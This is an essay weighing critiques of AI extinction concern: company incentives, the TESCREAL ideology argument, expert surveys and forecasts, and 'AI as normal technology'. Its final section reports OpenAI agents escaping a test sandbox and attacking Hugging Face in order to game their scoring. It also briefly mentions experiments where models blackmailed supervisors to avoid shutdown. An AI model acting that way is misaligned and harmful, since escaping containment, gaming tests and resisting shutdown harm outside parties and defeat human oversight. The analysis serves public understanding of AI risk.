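Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but an executive can be both at once. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When Altman wrote it, he had no product to advertise and no smaller rival to burden. That February he had written publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His fear seems to have been real, and it also gave him a reason to build a powerful company.

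A belief can be convenient and still be true. People find arguments more persuasive when the conclusion suits them, and an Anthropic employee with valuable shares has a financial incentive to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. This kind of bias doesn't require a conspiracy and leaves no incriminating documents. It probably affects conclusions about what to do, such as whether to keep building AI, more than the original belief that AI is dangerous, which many academics with no stake in Anthropic share.

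The most useful evidence comes from cases where safety and profit conflict. Private documents would help, particularly the comments companies send to legislators on draft bills. A private request from Anthropic for lower thresholds that caught start-ups, or for a ban on open-weight models, would prove Sacks's accusation, but none has become public. Evidence that Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement than it supports in speeches would strengthen Calvin's criticism, and the 2024 letter on SB 1047 and the leaked draft are both evidence of that kind.

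Anthropic's letter to Congress played down break-ins by its own model, whereas a company using danger as publicity would be glad to present them as proof of the model's power. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are hype, but it suggests that the company speaks more freely about the dangers of AI in general than about those that might attract a regulator's attention.

The revisions Cimino promised will be another test. If Anthropic's next text preserves states' power to suspend a dangerous model and lets the Commerce Department act before a long court fight, the company will have proposed rules that could stop a product launch worth billions of dollars. It will have to do so as a public company, whose shareholders can sell if they think it has put safety ahead of their returns.

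## Is the concern the product of an ideology?

Other critics accept that most people who warn of extinction are sincere, and ask where they got the belief. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave the best-known answer in a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent about ten years among longtermists before turning against them. Gebru and Torres argue that a cluster of related ideologies, descended from eugenics, drives both the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the fear that it will kill everyone.

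Gebru had made part of the argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, a Wired essay published weeks after FTX collapsed in 2022. She objected that wealthy effective altruists were steering AI research towards systems that harm people, in the name of saving humanity. In a 2023 discussion with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she first heard the idea more than ten years earlier, when someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighed every other problem. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of AI and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding and founding leading companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

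### The seven beliefs in TESCREAL

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because the paper had become unmanageable, as each mention of an influential person required a list of all the movements that person belonged to.

| Letters | Belief | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, and perhaps become a new species. |
| E | Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. |
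| S | Singularitarianism | Machines will one day improve themselves so fast that they transform the world. |
| C | Cosmism, in its modern form | Humanity's successors should colonise space and re-engineer the universe. |
| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better. |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. |

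Nick Bostrom fits nearly the whole list. Torres described him as a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity, is close to the leading modern cosmist, Ben Goertzel, and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Torres considers transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, and longtermism the part that joins its themes into one view of the future. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people could eventually live in the reachable universe, most of them as digital minds. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save 10<sup>18</sup> lives in expectation, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, reducing extinction risk matters more than correcting any present injustice. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters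 of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

### The descent from eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the historical part of Gebru and Torres's paper, in which they distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers wanted people with supposedly good traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it seem possible to "improve" people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in the 1950s, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

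To connect transhumanism with AGI, Gebru and Torres used the writings of prominent figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They found the same people in several of the movements, along with the same promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse. They also found discriminatory attitudes, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. One of the worst examples came from Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for a 1990s email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

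Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should be trying to build AGI, because a system meant to do anything has no defined use, so engineers cannot design adequate tests for it. They add that the pursuit of AGI consumes enormous resources and exploits workers, while the language of safety lets companies pose as humanity's guardians and avoid responsibility for the damage. They want researchers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose, which engineers can test.

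The link between transhumanism and eugenics is well documented, but it is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. Galton and his followers Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, all eugenicists, also developed much of modern statistics, including correlation and regression. Researchers now use those methods to detect racial bias in hiring software, and the methods' origin does not make the findings false. An idea's origin does matter if the idea repeats the original error. Gebru and Torres suggest that this has happened, through the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity of which more is always better. Some writing about superintelligence does make that assumption, but the extinction argument requires only that machines outperform people at particular things, such as planning, persuasion and programming.

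Gebru and Torres call discriminatory attitudes pervasive, but quotations from some prominent people don't establish how many others agreed with them. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's email. It is also unclear how many people wish to replace humanity. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent time among AI researchers in Silicon Valley, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview about a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people do. She did not think this belief was common in the AI companies, though she said it made progress on safety policy harder.

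Torres's account of how the companies began is more persuasive. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains why oil companies behave as they do but is at most half of the explanation for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were involved in these circles before they started the company, years before Google saw it as a way to make money. But Torres also claimed that almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without these ideologies, which is doubtful because computer scientists already hoped to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s.

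The objection about testing does not depend on this history, and someone could accept it while rejecting the rest of the paper. Governments test general models for particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but no set of tests can cover everything people might do with them. This objection appears before any mention of eugenics in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. The paper's practical conclusion is also close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it expects everyone to die otherwise.

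### Opponents in the same bundle

The acronym TESCREAL groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the most advanced AI research, with accelerationists, who want no limits on it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs it covers as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. Other critics of the label have called the idea behind it a conspiracy theory.

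Torres replies that the two camps imagine the same future, in which people become digital, colonise space and live forever, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres calling the two visions "more or less identical". Gebru gives the example of Elon Musk, who has repeatedly warned of an AI apocalypse and then helped start an AI company. He backed OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and set up xAI the same month he signed the 2023 pause letter.

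Musk fits the theory well, but many others do not. Gebru and Torres also list Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought the state bills on AI safety, and Jaan Tallinn, who has funded groups that campaigned for them. Peter Thiel, who is also on the list, once funded Yudkowsky's institute and now warns that a world government could stifle technology. Knowing that all three belong to the bundle does not help predict how they would respond to a proposed law. The acronym is more useful for tracing how certain ideas reached Silicon Valley than for explaining the present dispute, which is a disagreement about risk.

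Many effective altruists also have no interest in colonising space. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed, an information scholar at UCLA, discussed Mollie Gleiberman's distinction between "public" and "core" effective altruism. According to Gleiberman, appealing causes such as animal welfare bring people into a movement whose central beliefs about AI and transhumanism are much more contestable. This would explain why effective altruists' interests vary, but it is hard to test because outsiders cannot distinguish a donor who cares most about malaria from one who supports malaria charities to make the movement look respectable.

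### A community with its own forums and prizes

Ahmed and four colleagues, most of them from Princeton, took a more empirical approach, studying how people concerned about AI risk recruit newcomers, produce research and spread their ideas. Ahmed had known effective altruists as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they seemed a close but marginal group. She began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to make them less marginal. The team started with the grants of his FTX Future Fund and with 80,000 Hours, a careers website that ranks causes and advertises jobs.

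Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the same issue of First Monday as the TESCREAL paper. It opens with an imaginary student whose path they consider typical. She joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she goes to the forums to read research papers on making such models safer. She then realises that the community that influenced many of her decisions also influences companies, universities, the media and politicians.

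According to Overthink, most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, with some from philosophy, and they read much the same few books. They post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think time is short. Some professors used FTX money to take a semester off teaching, and regarded it as an ordinary grant without looking into the donor's aims. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest". Before the study began, she had also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they did not share all the beliefs and just liked the community.

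The team also studied prize competitions, which spread a research agenda efficiently because many people work on a question and the funder pays only the winners. Competitions can also reward dissent. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. A closed sect would be unlikely to do that, although the fund chose the question and decided which criticisms counted.

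Forums, reading lists and friendships exist in every academic field, so their presence doesn't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth, so they have no basis for comparison. Their own issue of First Monday was not very open either. Its editors told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers, partly because reviewers elsewhere had found some of the work too negative or too general. The editors saw mutual review as a way around a discipline that discourages criticism of power. People who post AI safety research on forums give similar reasons for avoiding academic journals.

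Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues, in a balanced version of the criticism, that the field has escaped academia's baggage but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses Ahmed's work, which it calls an ethnography, to describe a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes that researchers verify their claims openly, publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can challenge those claims.

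People in the field also disagree more than their shared reading list would suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, who were asked to give their own views and not defer to other people's. They were more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. But the sample was small and not random, and people who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe can still share the assumption that it might.

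### A small group choosing for everyone

The community's homogeneity is a political problem as well as an intellectual one. In the effective altruism movement's own 2020 survey, about seven in ten respondents were men and three-quarters were white. Gebru complains of "saviorism" by people who appointed themselves to protect humanity without consulting everyone else. Campaigners told Ahmed that the safety movement had gained a monopoly on visions of the future because it offered a vivid utopia while the campaigners were describing what was going wrong.

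Loi and colleagues explain why this can be hard to notice. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so a donor who pays to prevent it seems neutral. But people disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in an uncertain risk, and whether rights may be traded away for it. Those are political choices, though a formula for expected value can make them look technical. Loi and colleagues want affected communities and elected institutions to make these choices.

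Similar people may also overlook the same things. Ahmed, who had earlier researched China, noticed that many in the safety community assumed AGI would be less dangerous in American hands. She thought they ignored authoritarian tendencies in democracies. A more varied group might have questioned that assumption before it became an argument for building AI faster.

The democratic objection is about who decides, so it would hold even if the danger were real. It is strongest where donors pay for the staff who advise legislators. It is weaker as a reason to dismiss the warnings, because small, unrepresentative groups, such as the first campaigners against slavery, have often been the first to raise an issue. Elected politicians also kept the final say, and in Washington they refused most of what the movement wanted. No one consulted the public about building AGI either, and the Future of Life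 Institute's 2025 statement did at least make strong public support a condition for developing superintelligence.

### A cult, or a left-wing project

Conservative and libertarian critics also attribute the concern to an ideology, but they describe a different one. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult", and compared it with earlier movements that expected the end of the world. In September 2026 the conservative website Townhall attacked Dario Amodei's proposal to let evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside AI companies, calling the evaluators a "handpicked circle of woke adherents tied to a globalist left-wing movement".

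Gebru and Torres also compare the movement to a religion, and its talk of apocalypse and of saving the world gives the comparison some basis. The rationalist scene has produced some alarming offshoots, and prosecutors have linked members of one, the Zizians, to several killings. But a cult usually has a leader whom members must obey, and makes it hard to disagree or leave. Most of the people Andreessen had in mind have no common leader, argue with each other in public and work at rival companies. Torres was able to leave and build a career on criticising them.

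Townhall's best evidence concerns conflicts of interest. METR grew out of a group led by Paul Christiano, a friend and former colleague of Amodei. Christiano was also an early member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Donors close to effective altruism have supported people and groups around METR and invested in Anthropic. METR denies that it is too close to the companies to judge them. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators too, but they do not make METR left-wing.

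Critics on the left and right contradict each other most plainly about the movement's politics. Gebru and Torres portray the movement as full of racism and contempt for the poor, while Townhall calls much the same network "woke". Ahmed, following Gleiberman, calls effective altruism "inherently conservative" because it leaves capitalism alone. Most effective altruists place themselves left of centre in the movement's surveys, and "globalist" is roughly accurate for people who think a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, but neither label has much to do with AI. Andreessen denounces the supposed cult, yet Gebru and Torres count him among its members.

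Both sides also think that the calculations override individual rights and that the warnings help the largest AI companies, though one side expects the companies to escape regulation and the other expects them to write it. Townhall even calls for the government to enforce existing laws against discrimination and privacy violations, which is part of what many AI ethics researchers have been asking for.

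### Whether independent minds agree

A belief with a strange origin can still be true, but its origin affects how much weight to give to the number of people who hold it. Suppose a scientist is twice as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it is not. If ten scientists become alarmed independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If one of them persuades the other nine, who add no judgement of their own, their agreement only doubles the odds.

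Most real cases fall in between, including the two most important, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that neither man had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She thinks its members won them over, noting that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to interest either man in superintelligence.

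Their earlier resistance is evidence against the idea that they simply absorbed an ideology. They had known of the argument for years and accepted it only after language models improved dramatically, and both have cited that improvement as a reason. But they did not come up with the argument on their own, so their support is only partly independent. Other experts saw the same progress and drew different conclusions. Gebru mentioned Bengio's brother, also an AI researcher, who takes the opposite view, and Bengio's former colleague Kyunghyun Cho, who blames ideologies such as effective altruism for the talk of extinction.

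Norbert Wiener's warning shows more clearly that someone can arrive at the fear without the ideology. In the 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he wrote that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance comes "nearer and nearer". That was almost thirty years before the movements in the acronym began to organise. Wiener was also not enthusiastic about replacing human workers, and had written to the head of the American car workers' union in 1949 to warn him about automation. However, he had no advanced AI to study and could have been mistaken.

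The idea had also reached the public through films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. In a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the effective altruism forum, a longtime sceptic used this to question how much the movement had achieved. The commenter thought that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings about AI without the movement, given how quickly the technology was advancing. If that is right, effective altruists deserve less credit and blame for the concern.

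## Is the case for extinction too uncertain to guide policy?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable. But he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some critics think the second remark undermines the first. They argue that governments should not restrict anyone because of an estimate that nobody knows how to make.

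### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome rules, such as limits on publishing open-weight models, though they do not object to putting probabilities on unique events or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can accept. A forecaster could offer three kinds of reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them works for extinction.

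The most familiar way to estimate a risk is from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

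A tested theory can make up for a lack of data on how often an event happens. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable tested theory.

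A track record of predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1 percent, a ten-thousandfold exaggeration. Yet under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, showing reliably that the first was better would take about a trillion forecasts.

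Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters mostly err by overestimating the risk of extinction. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Researchers also have careers that depend on AI being acceptable, which could bias them toward underestimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor find reasons to suspect underestimates less persuasive and largely set them aside, because they think anyone who wants to restrict others must carry the burden of proof.

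A reader commenting below the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of prediction when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim also concerns an unprecedented event, with no frequencies or track record behind it.

### What researchers and forecasters say

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

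In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. One other version of the question covered only the next hundred years, and another covered only outcomes caused by a failure to control AI. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

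People who cite the survey often leave out the second half of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The respondents' figures also cover futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses power.

The median had doubled from 5 percent in 2023, while the mean had risen much less, from 16.2 percent. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

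The low response rate is a more serious problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take the 2023 survey because many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many others declined for the same reason, the results would overstate the concern.

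Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. These findings are good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the result, but they don't show what the 85 percent who never answered think.

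Wording can also change the answers greatly. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers about extinction have varied less, with all three versions of the question producing medians of 5 or 10 percent in 2023.

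The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method in late 2022. It paid AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, to debate the risks for months and try to change each other's minds, but few succeeded.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean of 16.2% |
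| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Mean of 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from almost zero to 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have beaten specialists in other fields. Results from the tournament's shorter-range questions have since weakened that argument, though they don't show that the experts' higher extinction estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI did reach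 that standard by then. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

Smaller polls mostly show that estimates depend heavily on who answers. The median attendee at a public Harvard event on AI risk put the danger at 40 to 60 percent before the discussion began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk up to 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, while others called the evidence very weak or declined to estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

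A figure can also spread without anyone adding new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question. Their median was 10 percent, twice the researchers' median in 2023. The models probably drew on published estimates, and people who have heard the same figure many times may do the same.

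Surveys about "catastrophe" need particular care because the word can cover events far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, counted as a catastrophe.

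The surveys refute the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes extinction seriously, but they don't show that those researchers want the same policy. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34 percent said faster global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 percent chose slower development. Researchers can also consider a 10 percent chance of disaster realistic and still worry more about other problems. In the same survey, far more were seriously worried about false information (83 percent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

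### From 0.01 percent to 10 percent

The choice of estimate matters in expected-value reasoning. Suppose a rule would remove one-hundredth of the extinction risk, and a government values each life at $1 million, roughly the least that rich countries typically spend to save one. The table counts only the 8 billion people now alive.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the rule prevents | Value of the rule | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $100 billion? |
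|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 8,000 | $8 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | $80 billion | Yes | No |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $800 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million | $8 trillion | Yes | Yes |

Chances of 0.01 percent and 1 percent both sound small to most people, but the case for the expensive rule depends on which is right. Policymakers may also read the figures differently than forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

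The size of the rule's effect in the table is also a guess. If the rule removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $80 billion even if the probability of extinction were 10 percent, and the expensive version would cost more than it was worth. If the rule made disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on AI development to do, a higher probability of extinction would make the rule worse.

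Averaging forecasts can also let one person's guess decide whether the expensive rule passes. If nine forecasters say 0.01 percent and one says 10 percent, the median is 0.01 percent but the mean is about 1 percent. Bates warned in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the FTX Future Fund's prize competition, that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent from out-of-control AI and thought the true figure was probably below 3 percent.

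Critics say this reasoning is open to abuse because a large enough imagined loss can make up for almost any lack of evidence. If the government also counted 10 trillion future people, the $100 billion rule would break even at a probability of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. An accelerationist could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion by imagining a plague that only a superintelligence could stop.

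However, the comparison with Pascal applies only to tiny probabilities. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less than 1 percent likely in a given year. Someone with good grounds for estimating a 1 percent risk of extinction could justify drastic action without appealing to future generations or infinite stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, so their case depends on the claim that nobody has good grounds for such an estimate.

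### Deciding without frequencies

Governments often have to prepare for disasters that have never happened. No two countries with large nuclear arsenals have fought a nuclear war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and limited their weapons without agreeing on how likely such a war was. Grace argues in AI Impacts' defence of its survey that rushing a technology and regulating it both rely on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

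*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that people hold with low confidence. But a legislator who ignores such a forecast usually acts as if the risk were close to zero, which is itself an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor give a stronger answer, that whoever wants to limit freedom must justify doing so. People who fear AI reply that companies are endangering everyone else without their consent, so the companies should have to show that the danger is small. The surveys cannot settle which side owes the other a justification.

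Some precautions are worthwhile under any estimate, so governments can adopt them without settling the dispute. The rule that costs $1 billion is worthwhile in every row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Fixing weak software protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from rogue AI, and screening DNA orders would make sense even without language models.

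In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They cited "a real risk" that AI would outrun human control but gave no probability, and they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Preparing to slow development requires much smaller sacrifices than stopping it, though critics may fear that a government with this ability would find reasons to use it.

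Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 10 percent will think modest precautions, such as incident reports and software repairs, are far too weak. The argument over probabilities therefore matters most for licences, moratoriums and limits on open-weight models, whose burdens are hard to justify if the danger is remote.

### A rival forecast and a rival route

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make their own forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, as well as criticising other people's. They expect AI to be "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, with enormous effects that people can still manage. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

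The prediction relies on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and public bodies to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A business would not give a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable at lesser tasks, so people would probably notice a badly set goal early. Swoboda and colleagues call a popular version of this idea the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They think drastic measures to prevent a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

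In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens conceded that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will have transformed the labour market by 2035. In the LessWrong version of the essay, the blogger objects that AI can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also offers little protection if the danger comes from inside an AI company, which can use its newest model on the day it finishes training. The paper's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, according to a favourable review in the law journal Jotwell.

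Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of their position in a November 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, written jointly with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who had described a future in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it came soon, though they still disagree about whether it will.

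Yann LeCun doubts that the leading companies are on a path to such AI. He argues that learning to predict text does not give language models the understanding of the physical world, or the ability to plan, that human-level intelligence requires. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considered them "not a viable path" to it. By then he had left Meta and founded a company working on an alternative, so he has money as well as his reputation at stake.

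If LeCun is right, the danger may be further away and come from a different kind of machine. It would still exist, because he expects machines to eventually match and surpass people. A system also does not need to understand the physical world to break into a computer, and by 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This progress still falls short of the runaway improvement in some versions of the extinction argument. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites programs that can change themselves to become better at making further changes, but cautions that they do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

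### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, much of the evidence that AI systems might turn against their developers came from staged experiments, such as simulations in which models blackmailed fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Sceptics could object that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step.

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored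 them so that they could game it.

OpenAI's researchers did not know about the break-in while running the test, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

Both investigators belong to the safety field and depended on OpenAI for access. But the basic facts have other support, since the victim reported the attack first and OpenAI accepted an embarrassing explanation.

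The attack seriously weakens the claim that such behaviour happens only in fiction or contrived experiments. OpenAI had set up the test, but Hugging Face was a real company that had no part in it. Like the racing-game program that only collects coins, the agents pursued a score in a way their makers had not intended. The attack also counts against the assumption that staff would notice a badly set goal early, since hundreds of agents cooperated on it and their developer took about a week to trace it to them.

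Narayanan and Kapoor's view is still consistent with much of this. Poor isolation and weak monitoring are ordinary security failures with known fixes, and the agents misbehaved in a test, which is where a cautious company would want to discover the problem. The test was about hacking, so the agents were already trying to break into something. Their choice of target and the scale of their cooperation were the surprising parts.

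The attack was a long way from causing extinction. The agents were trying to get a better test result, and people were able to contain them. To cause a permanent loss of control, AI systems would have to keep themselves running against determined opposition, gather far more resources and defeat everyone's attempts to stop them. People who fear AI can fairly reply that breaking into another company to improve a score is a small case of instrumental convergence, in which a harmless goal leads a system to seek access it was never meant to have. The attack shows that this tendency can appear, but not how far it would go in a more capable system.

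The attack also does not bring the two sides' estimates together. Suppose it was three times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, though that factor is itself a guess. Someone who had put the risk at 1 percent should then raise their estimate to about 3 percent, and someone who had put it at 0.01 percent should raise theirs to about 0.03 percent. The first estimate would still be 100 times the second.

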